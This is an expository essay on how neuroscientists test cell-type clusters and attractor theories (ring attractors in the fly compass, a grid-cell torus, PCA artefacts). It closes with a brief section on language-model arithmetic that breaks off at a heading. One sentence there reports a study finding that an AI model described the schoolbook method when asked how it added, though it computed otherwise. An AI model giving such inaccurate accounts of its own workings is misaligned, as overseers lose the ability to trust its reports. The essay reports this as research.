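Researchers usually display clusters on a flat plot with a dot for each cell. The two common plotting methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to place cells close together if they are neighbours in the full data. The clusters often look like separate islands. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that such plots are a poor guide to the data. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the plot with its 30 nearest neighbours in the full data. On their measure, where 0 means identical lists and 1 means no overlap, the average was consistently above 0.7. A score of 0.7 corresponds to about 14 shared neighbours out of 30.

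Chari and Pachter also plotted points from a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. The sheet is continuous, so it served as a null test for gaps, but with some settings UMAP broke it into separate islands. Islands on a plot are therefore weak evidence of separate cell types.

Their best-known demonstration was a program that arranges cells in the shape of an elephant. This plot preserved the distances between cell types, and the spread within them, about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result but objected that biologists use the plots mainly to see groups and neighbours, not distances. On t-SNE and UMAP plots, a cell's type matched that of its neighbours more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with less than 62 per cent on the elephant. The type labels came from earlier clustering,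 which could have biased the comparison, so Lause and colleagues repeated it on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

This is good evidence that the plots are not arbitrary. But a plot can keep cells of one type together and still show gaps that do not exist. One of the measures Lause and colleagues used also rises as the types appear further apart. Both sides agree that the plots distort distances and that researchers should not use them for quantitative analysis.

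Researchers also use these plots to confirm their clusters. Chari and Pachter point out that common software passes the same network of neighbours to both the clustering and plotting programs. If the network is misleading, both results can be wrong in the same way. The same problem arose when microbiologists took two pictures of a bacterium after the same chemical fixation.

### Testing whether a split comes from noise

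Testing whether gene activity differs between two clusters is a misleading check if the test uses the data that produced the clusters. Suppose the activity of one gene follows a bell curve in 100 cells of a single type, and a program splits the cells at the middle. The averages of the two halves will differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. An ordinary t-test will give a t-value of about 13, when a value of 2 is usually enough to claim a difference. In simulations in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (Chen and Gao, 2026), this kind of test found a difference in 85 to 100 per cent of runs in which there was none.

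Chen and Gao's solution is to compare the observed difference only with differences in data that the program would have divided into the same clusters. Large differences are normal in such data, so a difference has to be larger still to count as evidence. Grabski, Street and Irizarry (2022), in *Significance analysis for clustering with single-cell RNA-sequencing data*, built a test into the clustering. Their program divides the cells into a tree of smaller and smaller groups. At each division, it estimates how separate the two groups would look if all their cells came from one population, and keeps the division only if the observed groups are more separate than that. In the version published in 2023, they applied the test to atlases of the human lung and the mouse cerebellum. They found several cases of over-clustering and recovered cell types that experiments had already validated.

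Sant and colleagues compared fifteen clustering methods, including their own program, CHOIR, on 25 simulated data sets that each contained a single population. Only CHOIR, one other method, and the program by Grabski and colleagues consistently avoided splitting the population. Five of the methods had to split it because they assume at least two clusters. In a real mixture of 190 cancer cell lines, five of six methods made the opposite error and merged some of the lines, while CHOIR kept them all apart. Because CHOIR's developers ran these comparisons, an independent one would be more convincing.

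CHOIR also split two of the cell lines into proliferating and non-proliferating cells. The same split appeared in larger, independent data sets, so it was real. But a cell that stops dividing has not necessarily become a different type of cell, and biologists usually describe such a difference as one of cell state.

A significant difference between clusters also does not show that there is a gap between them. If gene activity changes gradually across a tissue, cells at the two ends really differ, and a good test should detect this. These tests can therefore protect researchers from mistaking noise for structure, but not from dividing a gradient into separate types.

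### Counts in the mouse brain atlases

Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, sorted about four million cells from the mouse brain into 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters. Langlieb and colleagues (2023) sequenced cell nuclei instead of whole cells and reported 5,030 clusters. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*, measured gene activity by imaging slices of brain, which preserves each cell's position. They described more than 5,000 clusters belonging to more than 300 major cell types, but they combined their images with single-cell sequencing data, so their total is not an independent count.

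The number of types in these atlases depends on which level of the hierarchy one counts. Hongkui Zeng, a senior author on the atlas by Yao and colleagues, argued in a 2022 review that cell types are products of evolution and development. She proposed starting classification with gene activity and adding shape, connections and function. On this view, the 5,322 clusters are hypotheses about types, and researchers still have to test them.

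*Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain* (French, Suresh and Gillis, 2025) checked whether the two sequencing atlases contain the same clusters. It found 2,009 pairs in which each cluster was the other's best match, covering about 38 per cent of the clusters in one atlas and 40 per cent in the other. In 81 per cent of these pairs, both clusters had most of their cells in the same brain region. The centres of the paired clusters were 0.43 millimetres apart on average, compared with 0.95 millimetres for the next closest matches. Neither the clustering nor the matching used position, so the agreement in position is good evidence that many pairs contain the same populations.

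A mutual best match between two atlases is weaker evidence that the matched populations are separate types. If two atlases cut the same gradient into 100 equal pieces, with one atlas's cuts shifted by a third of a piece, nearly every piece would still have a mutual best match. If atlases often divide gradients this way, a cluster's best match should be hard to distinguish from the runner-up. French and colleagues found that it often was. The average score for telling the two apart was about 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

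French and colleagues also looked at studies that had matched their own groups of cells to the clusters in the atlas by Yao and colleagues. One study grouped cells by methylation, chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes are active. Its 4,673 groups covered most of the clusters, but only 145 pairs corresponded one to one. Another study used gene activity, the same property that defined the clusters, to sort neurons that send fibres to the spinal cord into 76 types. These types corresponded to 291 clusters, with no one-to-one matches. Two groupings can therefore fail to match even when both come from gene activity, perhaps because one is finer than the other, or because the program that aligns cells from different animals makes mistakes. So the mismatches in the first study may not mean that methylation and gene activity divide cells differently. Disagreements between measurements of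 the same cell are easier to interpret.

### Recording and sequencing the same neuron

Patch-seq provides several measurements from a single neuron. A researcher presses a fine glass pipette against the cell and records how the cell fires when current flows in. The pipette also fills the cell with a substance that later makes the cell's shape visible under a microscope. The researcher then sucks out some of the cell's contents and sequences the RNA.

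Scala and colleagues applied this to more than 1,300 neurons from the mouse motor cortex in 2021. The broad families that sequencing had identified had almost no overlap in shape and firing. For example, neurons of the *Pvalb* family typically fire very fast, and many wrap their fibres around the bodies of other neurons, while many of the *Sst* family send fibres up to the surface of the cortex. Within a family, however, neighbouring clusters had similar shapes and firing patterns, often with no clear boundary between them. Neurons with more similar gene activity also tended to have more similar shapes and firing patterns.

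In 2020, Gouwens and colleagues recorded more than 4,200 inhibitory neurons from the mouse visual cortex and traced the shapes of about 500 of them. They started with about 60 types based on gene activity and ended with 28 whose members were similar in gene activity, shape and firing. Some of the original types may still be real, since a few hundred shapes could be too few to reveal small differences. But showing that there are about 60 types would take evidence beyond these data.

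The methods mostly have different sources of error. For example, RNA from a neighbouring cell can contaminate the sequencing, but it does not change how the neuron fires. So when gene activity and firing both separate two families, the separation is unlikely to be an artefact. The same reasoning supports the gradients, because noise in one measurement would not make it vary in step with another.

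### Regular spacing in the retina

The retina is a thin sheet of cells at the back of the eye. Each type of neuron in it has to cover the whole image, and in many types the cells keep a minimum distance from others of the same type. Their positions are close to random relative to cells of other types. Single-cell sequencing breaks up the tissue, so a clustering program has no information about this spacing.

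In 1978 Heinz Wässle and H. J. Riemann measured how regularly cells of one type are spaced by dividing the average distance from each cell to its nearest neighbour of the same type by the standard deviation of those distances. The ratio is about 1.9 for randomly placed points and usually above 3 for regularly spaced types. If a proposed type actually combines two types, the ratio will fall, because nothing keeps the two types apart and some of their cells will lie right next to each other.

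The ratio is less useful for detecting a wrongly split type. Suppose half the cells in a square grid disappear at random. Of those that remain, 15 in 16 still have at least one of their four closest neighbours (1 − 1/2⁴), so the typical nearest distance hardly changes. Researchers can instead look for holes in the pattern and check whether cells from another proposed type fill them.

In 2016 Shekhar and colleagues sequenced about 25,000 bipolar cells, which carry signals from the light-sensitive cells to deeper layers of the retina. They found 15 types, including every type already known from other methods. They then labelled cells using the genes active in each cluster and checked that the labelled cells had the expected shapes.

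Biologists have also classified ganglion cells, which send the retina's output to the brain, in several ways. Bae and colleagues found 47 types by shape in 2018, Tran and colleagues found 46 by gene activity in 2019, and Goetz and colleagues found 42 among 1,859 cells by their responses to light in 2022. Because the groupings could differ even though the totals were similar, Goetz and colleagues measured shape or gene activity in some of the cells whose responses they had recorded, and used these cells to align the three classifications.

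Some of these types also matter to how the retina develops. In 2012 Kay, Chu and Sanes showed that in two types of retinal neuron, cells use the protein MEGF10 to keep their distance from others of the same type. Removing the gene for this protein disrupted their regular spacing. This experiment is stronger evidence than regular spacing alone, because it shows that the cells respond differently to members of their own type. But it covered only two types, and most of the brain has no such regular pattern to test.

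### A worm with named neurons

The hermaphrodite of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and each has a name. In 1986 John White and colleagues grouped them into 118 classes by the shapes and connections seen in electron microscope pictures. These classes are close to ground truth for checking cell types found by sequencing, although they are themselves a classification based on anatomy.

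In 2021 Taylor and colleagues sequenced about 70,000 neurons from many worms and found a distinct pattern of gene activity for every class. They also split a few classes further. For example, White and colleagues had put the two ASE neurons, one on each side of the head, in the same class, but the two differ in gene activity. The left one responds mainly to sodium and the right one to chloride and potassium. Biologists had discovered this difference in function before the sequencing study, so it independently supports the finer division.

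The test was not blind, however. Taylor and colleagues named their clusters using genes that earlier work had linked to particular neurons, and they reanalysed some clusters that seemed to contain several classes. An analyst without this information might have stopped dividing the clusters too early. In 2017 Cao and colleagues sequenced nearly 50,000 cells from whole worm larvae and defined profiles for only 27 cell types, including muscle and other tissues. But they had far fewer neurons than Taylor and colleagues, and some classes have only one or two neurons in each worm.

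The worm is also an easy case because its classes contain fewer than three neurons on average and develop in almost the same way in every animal. By contrast, one cluster in the atlas by Yao and colleagues contains 264,669 of the sequenced cells. The success in worms shows that gene activity can identify types defined by anatomy, but not how finely biologists should divide such a large population.

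### Types from wiring

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and their connections. Researchers trace it in electron microscope images and can use it to define cell types by wiring, without using gene activity. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a connectome of the whole brain of a female fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. Schlegel and colleagues sorted these neurons into 8,453 types, some with known functions, such as those in the fly's compass circuit.

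They compared the result with the hemibrain, an earlier connectome of part of another fly's brain. They could match nearly all of its neurons by shape, but could not reliably find about a third of the cell types other researchers had proposed for it. They therefore suggested that cells form a type if each is more similar to cells in another brain than to any other cell in its own. Under this definition, differences that occur in only one individual cannot create a type. This rule is better than choosing a resolution by eye, but how finely it divides cells still depends on how researchers measure similarity.

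Berg and colleagues extended the comparison in 2025 to a male fly's central nervous system, in which they described 11,691 cell types. They matched 7,319 types in the central brain between male and female, and 114 of these differed between the sexes. Another 262 types appeared only in the male and 69 only in the female. Because the comparison used one animal of each sex, some of these differences could be individual variation, but most types recurred in a third brain that other people had prepared and imaged.

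The largest comparable map for mice covers about a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. Schneider-Mizell and colleagues used part of it in 2025 to study the connections of all the inhibitory neurons in a population of 1,352 cells. Many of these neurons connected to some kinds of cell and avoided others close by. One group specialised in inhibiting basket cells, which are themselves inhibitory.

Electron microscope images contain no information about gene activity, so Gamlin and colleagues (2025) used Patch-seq data to link neurons' shapes to gene activity. They trained a program to predict a neuron's type from its shape, using the 28 types of Gouwens and colleagues, and applied it to neurons in the connectome. Within the *Sst* family, neurons of different predicted types connected to different targets. This supports the types, since connections were not used to define them. The support is only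 partly independent, though, because the shape of a neuron's fibres limits which cells it can reach.

The result was different for excitatory neurons. Weis and colleagues (2025) analysed the branches of more than 30,000 of them from the same map and concluded that their shapes mostly form a continuum, with a few exceptions in the deeper layers. Earlier anatomists had divided the same kinds of neuron into discrete types by shape, so sorting by shape, like clustering gene activity, can turn a continuum into categories.

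### What a cell type is

Some biologists think cell types are natural kinds, meaning they would exist even if no one classified them. In 2016 Detlev Arendt and colleagues defined a cell type as a set of cells that evolve together, partly independently of other cells. They suggested this is possible because each type has its own combination of regulatory proteins, which switch other genes on and off. Experiments on worms support this. Without the regulatory protein CHE-1, ASE neurons fail to switch on the genes that normally distinguish them.

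On this view, if two measurements of a cell's type conflict, at least one is misleading, perhaps because it is noisy, detected a temporary state, or was taken at the wrong time. Liqun Luo's group found an example of bad timing in flies in 2017. Certain neurons in the fly's smell system are classed by where they connect, but closely related classes have indistinguishable gene activity in adults. When the group sequenced the neurons during development, while they were forming their connections, the classes had clearly different gene activity. Someone with only the adult data could have wrongly concluded that wiring and gene activity divide these cells differently.

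Others regard many types as useful divisions of a continuum. Mark Cembrowski and Vilas Menon argued in 2018 that neurons often vary continuously within accepted types. If so, two measurements should disagree mainly about cells near a boundary and still put the cells in roughly the same order. More data would improve the estimate of each cell's position but would not settle where to draw the boundary. Scala and colleagues found this pattern within families of cortical neurons. A continuum doesn't fit the differences between families, where they found hardly any intermediate cells.

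A third view is that several classifications are correct, depending on which property a biologist wants to explain. The philosopher John Dupré defended a general version of this view, which he called promiscuous realism, in 1993. If this view is right, some disagreements will remain however good the measurements become, and each classification will best predict its own kind of property. For example, a grouping by connections would predict where a signal goes, while a grouping by gene activity would predict which drugs affect the cell.

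A mismatch between wiring and gene activity in adult animals would be weak evidence for this view, because the fly results suggest that the genes that guided the fibres may no longer be active in adults. A better test would group mouse neurons by their gene activity while their fibres are growing, then compare these groups with where the fibres end. If the two classifications still cut across each other, the third view would have much better support.

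The evidence so far suggests that most worm neurons and many retinal neurons fall into natural kinds, since independent methods find the same groups. Within the families of cortical neurons, it suggests that cells vary continuously. Researchers who find a new cluster in the cortex therefore have good reason to expect its cells to be similar, but less reason to expect a boundary between them and other cells.

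## Ring and torus patterns in navigation neurons

In research on navigation, theory partly came before discovery, whereas biologists who cluster cells usually find a group first and then ask what it corresponds to. In the 1990s, theorists described a ring-shaped network that could keep track of which way an animal is facing, and about twenty years later experimenters found one in the fruit fly. A similar theory about position led researchers to look for a torus, the shape of a doughnut's surface, in recordings from rats. The evidence is strong in both cases, though stronger for the fly. Loops in other neural recordings are harder to interpret because common analysis methods can create them.

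### How a ring of neurons holds a heading

In the 1980s James Ranck discovered neurons in rats that fire when the head points in a particular direction, wherever the rat is. Many of these head direction cells keep their preferred directions in the dark, so the brain must be able to hold a heading without seeing landmarks. Several theorists proposed that it does so with a ring attractor. *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* describes this as a network in which neighbouring neurons connect to form a ring, and the position of a bump of activity on the ring stands for the angle. The ring describes how the neurons connect, so they need not be arranged in a circle in the tissue.

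Such a bump lasts if neurons excite their neighbours and inhibit the whole ring. For example, imagine twelve neurons that stand for headings 30 degrees apart. Each neuron's firing rate settles at

2 × (sum of its two neighbours' rates) − (sum of all twelve rates) + 4,

or at zero if the result is negative. The 4 is a background input that is the same for every neuron. Suppose three neighbours fire at rates of 3, 5 and 3 and the others are silent, so the total is 11. The middle neuron gets 2 × 6 − 11 + 4 = 5, and those on either side of it get 2 × 5 − 11 + 4 = 3. The next neurons out get 2 × 3 − 11 + 4 = −1, so they stay silent, as do the rest. The bump therefore maintains itself, although nothing in the input indicates a heading.

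The same arithmetic works around any of the twelve neurons, so the network can hold any of twelve headings. Two equal bumps can balance, but not for long, because once one becomes slightly stronger, it increases the inhibition on the other and takes over. To follow the animal's turns, most models add a second set of neurons that become active during a turn and push the bump left or right.

Position on a floor has two dimensions, so theorists imagined a sheet of neurons with its left edge joined to its right edge and its top to its bottom, which makes a torus. A bump that moves off one edge reappears at the opposite one. As a rat runs in a straight line, the bump can therefore pass the same neuron repeatedly, making it fire at regularly spaced places. This could explain grid cells, which May-Britt and Edvard Moser's group described in 2005. Each grid cell fires at many places that form a hexagonal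 pattern across the floor. Cells whose patterns have the same spacing and orientation belong to a module, and in the models each module has its own torus.

### Predictions made in advance

These theories made predictions that nobody could test at the time. A ring attractor should have a single bump of activity that moves smoothly to neighbouring positions and suppresses any competitor. Its connections should provide local excitation and broad inhibition. In a grid-cell module, the combined activity should stay on a torus, and each cell should keep its place on that torus in different environments and during sleep.

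Philosophers disagree about whether a theory gains more support from a result it predicted than from one it was built to explain. John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes thought the order made no difference, since the data and the theory are the same either way. That seems right in principle, but a researcher who sees the data first usually has more freedom to choose a theory that fits. If noise has an independent 5 per cent chance of producing each of 20 recognisable shapes, a researcher willing to report any of them has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰), compared with 5 per cent for a researcher who named one shape in advance. An early prediction is therefore good evidence that nobody chose the shape to fit the data.

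Theorists already knew that head direction cells in rats work in the dark, and they built the ring attractor models to reproduce this, so it was not a prediction in this sense. The connections and the competition between bumps were better tests of the models.

### The compass in the fly's brain

The ellipsoid body is a ring-shaped structure near the centre of a fruit fly's brain. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman imaged neurons that divide it into 16 wedges. As *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex* describes, they held the fly's head still while it walked on a floating ball, and its steps controlled a picture on the surrounding screen. A single bump of activity moved around the ring as the fly turned. The bump persisted in the dark and when the fly stood still. According to *A computational model of the integration of landmarks and motion*, the bump was about 82 degrees wide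 with a single bar on the screen and 85 degrees with a complex scene. This fits the idea that the network sets the width, since a direct response to the picture would probably have changed more.

Several bumps in response to a complex scene, or a bump that vanished in the dark, would have counted against the theory. However, anatomists already knew that the tissue was ring-shaped, so the shape of the recorded pattern was not itself surprising. These neurons could also have been only displaying a heading computed elsewhere in the brain.

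Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested this by moving the bump. In flies whose compass neurons responded to laser light, they activated a small part of the ring while imaging all of it. As a new bump formed at the chosen place, the old one faded out. When they turned the laser off, the artificial bump settled at a normal strength and stayed for several seconds or drifted slowly away. If the neurons had only displayed a heading from elsewhere, the old bump should have come back. The manipulation is persuasive because the artificial bump then behaved like a natural one.

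The old bump might have disappeared because the new one blocked visual signals to the rest of the ring. Kim and colleagues therefore stimulated two places at once, keeping one laser constant and increasing the power of the other. Above some power, the second bump always suppressed the first, which suggests that the neurons inhibit one another. A simpler circuit in which the strongest neuron suppresses the others would also produce a single bump, but that bump should sometimes vanish and reappear far away, whereas the real bump drifted gradually around the ring in the dark.

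Kim and colleagues also compared two possible connection patterns. If excitation is narrow and inhibition is even, making the bump jump 90 or 180 degrees should take the same input. If the connections instead vary as a cosine around the ring, the longer jump should take more. They found no significant difference in the input needed. This is weak evidence by itself, because a small experiment can easily miss a difference, but the strength of the input also matched the first model and was too low for the second.

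In these tethered, flying flies, the bump seldom followed turns in the dark, perhaps because tethering removed feedback from the fly's balance organs. It does follow turns in the dark in walking flies, and *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* traced this to a second population of neurons that encodes turning speed and moves the bump, much as the theory required. Flies also seem to use the compass. *Coordination through Inhibition* tested flies on a task that required them to remember a direction, and found that disrupting the circuit that stabilises the bump caused different problems from disrupting the circuit that updates it.

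For years, modellers mostly guessed the connections in the fly's central complex from how much its neurons overlapped under a light microscope. Franconville, Beron and Jayaraman (2018), in *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex*, tested 70 pairs of cell types by activating one type and imaging the other. Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues (2021), in *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, then used electron microscopy to map all the region's neurons and their synapses. The map contains loops through which compass neurons excite others that represent similar headings, connections that shift activity in either direction around the ring, and inhibitory neurons that reach across it.

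If the loops had linked compass neurons with unrelated headings, the theory would have been wrong about this circuit. The connectome is also independent of the imaging as evidence, because errors in tracing neurons have different causes from errors in measuring activity. But Kim and colleagues note that a wide range of networks can act as ring attractors, which makes the test less strict. Some of the inhibition is also strongest between neurons with opposite headings, so it is less even than in the model they favoured. The connectome therefore supports the general theory more clearly than it supports that model.

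### Finding a torus in grid cells

Researchers have to look for a torus in the combined activity of grid cells because the cells do not physically form one in the tissue. At any moment, the firing rates of 149 cells are 149 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in 149-dimensional space. A long recording gives a cloud of these points.

Persistent cohomology is a way to find the shape of such a cloud. A program puts a small ball around every point, expands all the balls together, and records the radii at which each hole appears and closes. For example, if twelve points are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring balls touch at a radius of 0.26 and enclose a hole, which closes when the radius reaches 1. An accidental gap among scattered points usually closes much sooner. The program draws each hole's lifetime as a bar, and the long bars indicate the shape.

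| Shape | Separate pieces | Loops | Enclosed cavities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hollow sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

One of the torus's loops goes around the hole in the doughnut and the other goes around the tube. The cavity is the space inside the tube.

Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded six modules in three rats while the rats looked for food in an open box. Excluding cells that also responded strongly to head direction left 65 to 149 cells per module. They kept the 15,000 moments with the most activity, used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each to six numbers, and thinned the resulting points to 1,200. Six is a natural choice because a hexagonal pattern is the sum of three waves, each of which needs a sine and a cosine.

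All six modules had the four long bars of a torus. These were longer than any bar in 1,000 shuffles, in which Gardner and colleagues shifted each cell's activity in time by a different random amount. Because other shapes can have similar bars, they also used the two loops to assign each moment a position on the torus. Most cells fired at a single place on it. In five of the six modules, a cell's firing in the open box depended more closely on this position than on the rat's location.

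The rats also ran on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel in the same room. Single cells' hexagonal patterns became less regular there, but the torus remained and the cells kept their places on it. Maps of their firing on the torus had an average correlation of 0.79 between the two environments, compared with 0.01 for shuffled maps.

Gardner and colleagues found the torus in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. In those modules, the correlations with the open box were 0.80 and 0.83 respectively. One module, with only 72 cells, had no torus in either kind of sleep. Another lacked one only in slow-wave sleep, and the torus appeared there when they analysed just the 69 cells that tend to fire in bursts. This is weaker evidence because they tried it after the first analysis had failed, although they had identified these cells from activity while the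 rat was awake.

### Would any periodic cells trace a torus?

Suppose grid cells don't influence one another, and each simply responds to the rat's position with the same repeating pattern, shifted by some amount. When the rat moves by one full repeat, every cell returns to the same firing rate, so the combined activity depends only on where the rat is within one tile of the pattern. Leaving the tile at one edge is the same as entering it at the opposite edge, which makes the tile a torus. Finding a torus in an awake rat would then add little to what was already known about single cells. *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* similarly distinguishes structure that periodic inputs impose from structure that the network generates.

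The shuffles do not answer this objection, because they remove every relation between cells, including any that comes from responding to the same position. *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) tests the objection more directly by simulating 75 cells that responded independently to a rat's recorded path. When the cells' firing rates also rose and fell together four and eight times a second, as real grid cells' rates do, the simulation produced a torus much like the real one. It rarely did so without these oscillations. Connections between grid cells are therefore not needed to explain the torus in an awake rat.

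However, periodic patterns alone do not guarantee a detectable torus. di Sarra and colleagues moved each recorded spike by a random amount, typically a few tenths of a second, and the torus disappeared although the cells' hexagonal patterns hardly changed. They also found that the result depended heavily on selecting the moments with the most activity. In a recording of limited length, detecting the torus therefore depends on timing and analysis choices as well as on the spatial patterns.

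The sleep data are better evidence against the objection. A sleeping rat's position does not change, so it would not keep the activity of independent cells, like those di Sarra and colleagues simulated, on the torus. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* provides related evidence from mice that ran on a wheel with their heads fixed. The mice could only move forwards or backwards along a virtual track, but their grid cell activity still formed a two-dimensional torus. Its alignment with the track shifted, sometimes even when the experimenters had changed nothing, so the torus was not a copy of the mouse's path.

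But grid cells could still inherit the torus from another group of neurons that stays active during sleep. Gardner and colleagues argue against the hippocampus as the source, because the relations between its cells change across environments and states in which the torus stays the same. This is a good argument, but it covers only one possible source, and they accept that such inputs might work alongside connections between grid cells. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* adds that simulated cells can produce a torus in their activity with connections arranged along a single dimension, so the activity need not reflect the shape of the wiring. To match the evidence from the fly, experimenters would need to move the activity to a new place on the torus and see whether it stays there.

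### Oscillations that the analysis creates

The PCA step that Gardner and colleagues used can create patterns that are not in the data. The first component is the weighted sum of the signals that varies most, and each later component accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. In 2023 Maxwell Shinn showed that these components can oscillate even when the data do not, and he called the resulting patterns phantom oscillations.

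| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A + B | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| A − B | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Apart from a change of scale, PCA returns the sum and the difference of the activity of neurons A and B, which account for 70 and 30 per cent of the variation. Each neuron's activity rises and falls once, but the difference rises above zero and then falls below it. Plotting the sum against the difference gives a closed loop, although neither neuron influences the other and B only responds later than A.

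The same thing happens with many neurons. If one neuron has the signal z(t) and another responds earlier by a short time τ, the second neuron's signal is approximately z(t) + τz′(t), where z′ is the rate of change of z. PCA then tends to return one component shaped like z and another shaped like z′. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* reports components of this kind in a memory experiment and describes them as likely artefacts, because the neurons came from separate sessions in which response timing varied.

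Smoothness can also produce waves. If a signal changes gradually, most of its variation is slow, so the first component is usually a slow wave and later ones are faster. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes this as the typical sign of phantom oscillations, with a different frequency in each component and more variance in the lower frequencies. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, point out that nearly everything changes gradually over time and space. Components plotted against each other therefore often form shapes that look meaningful.

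Phantom oscillations are an unlikely explanation for the grid-cell torus. The shuffled recordings were as smooth as the originals and went through the same analysis, but did not produce equally long bars. A fixed order of firing is also unlikely to explain it, because the rats took irregular paths and the cells kept their places on the torus during sleep.

### Rotations in motor cortex

In 2012 Mark Churchland and colleagues reported that activity in monkeys' motor cortex rotates while the animals reach for a target. They described the activity with the equation

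dX/dt = MX,

where X is the state of the population and M is a matrix chosen so that X always changes at right angles to itself. In two dimensions this means dx/dt = −ωy and dy/dt = ωx, which makes the state circle at a rate set by ω. Their method, jPCA, finds the plane in which such a rotation fits best. *Self-configuring feedback loops for sensorimotor control* describes the oscillation as brief, lasting about 200 milliseconds. Churchland and colleagues took it as a sign that motor cortex is a dynamical system, in which the present activity largely determines what comes next, and that its neurons do not simply encode properties of the movement such as its direction.

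jPCA is designed to find rotations, so it returns the best-fitting one even if the fit is poor. In *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* (2019), Mikhail Lebedev and colleagues re-examined the recordings. They found that rotations appear whenever neurons reach their peak activity in a consistent order, as in the table above. Simple simulations with no realistic features of motor cortex also produced rotations. They concluded that the rotations reveal little about how the brain controls movement.

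Supporters of the dynamical view had already accepted that delays can produce rotations. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* (2016) simulated neurons that encoded hand velocity with different delays, and their activity rotated too. As a control, the study reassigned each neuron's responses among different reaches while preserving the overall correlations between neurons. This changed the rotations little in the simulated activity but weakened them in the real recordings. In 2017 Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham generated random data with the same correlations across times, neurons and reaches as the recordings. The rotations in motor cortex were stronger than in these data, so the correlations alone did not explain them.

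These controls are good evidence that the rotations are more than a product of jPCA, but they do not show that motor cortex generates them by itself. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021) found similar rotations in the part of the cortex that receives sensation from the body. Rotations also appeared in artificial networks that used feedback to control a simulated arm, even after the connections within each network were removed. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024) attributed the rotations to waves of activity that travel across groups of neurons. If so, the order of firing that Lebedev and colleagues described is a real feature of the brain, though a different one from what Churchland and colleagues proposed.

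Better detection will probably not settle the question. *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior* (2026) introduces a method that can find rotations even when they account for little of the variation, and reports them in recordings from monkeys' motor cortex. But the method also finds rotations in data that do not come from neurons. To learn what produces the rotations in motor cortex, researchers could push the activity to a different point in its cycle and see whether it continues from there, much as Kim and colleagues moved the fly's bump.

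### What a wiring diagram leaves open

Researchers have now mapped the wiring of the fly's compass and recorded its activity, but these data do not fully determine how it works. The synapse counts in a connectome do not directly show how strong each connection is or how easily each neuron fires.

In the twelve-neuron network described earlier, an excitation of 2 lets the bump rest only at twelve positions, each centred on a neuron. With an excitation of about 1.618, the bump can also rest anywhere between them. A slightly higher or lower value makes it slide towards one of twelve preferred positions again. All these networks have the same wiring diagram, but only the one tuned to about 1.618 can hold every heading accurately. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (2024) showed that even very small networks can hold a continuous range of headings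 if their connections are tuned in this way, but they are then sensitive to noise and small tuning errors.

Modellers often choose the missing connection strengths by searching for values that make the circuit behave as expected. *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits*, for instance, accepted only strengths that gave a ring attractor. Finding such strengths shows that the wiring can produce a ring attractor, but the same wiring might do something else with other strengths.

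Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar examined this problem in 2025 with artificial networks whose properties they knew. They gave a second network the same connections as the first but treated the properties of its individual neurons as unknown. Training the second network to perform the same task often did not give it the same activity. When they also trained it to match recordings from a small subset of the first network's neurons, it could usually predict the activity of the rest.

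Recordings from the fly can narrow the possibilities in the same way. If the bump keeps settling at the same few positions in the dark, the connections are probably not tuned precisely enough to hold every heading. If the bump can rest anywhere, the connections probably are that precise, or something outside the mapped circuit is correcting it.

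## Matching an algorithm to a neural network: the carried digit in addition

Researchers know the exact strength of every connection in a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, whereas nobody has measured every connection in the fly's compass. They can also record or change any activation in the model, but they can still disagree about which algorithm it follows. One example is Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024 and which adds two-digit numbers correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. Children learn to add such numbers by carrying a one when the final digits add up to ten or more, and researchers have asked whether anything inside the model corresponds to the carried digit.

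Correct answers do not show that a network carries digits, because there are other ways to add. A network could estimate that 27 + 64 is between 87 and 96, work out separately that the last digit is 1, and combine the two to get 91 without carrying. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds roughly this way, although it described the schoolbook method when they asked how it had done the sum.

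### Swapping one value between two sums

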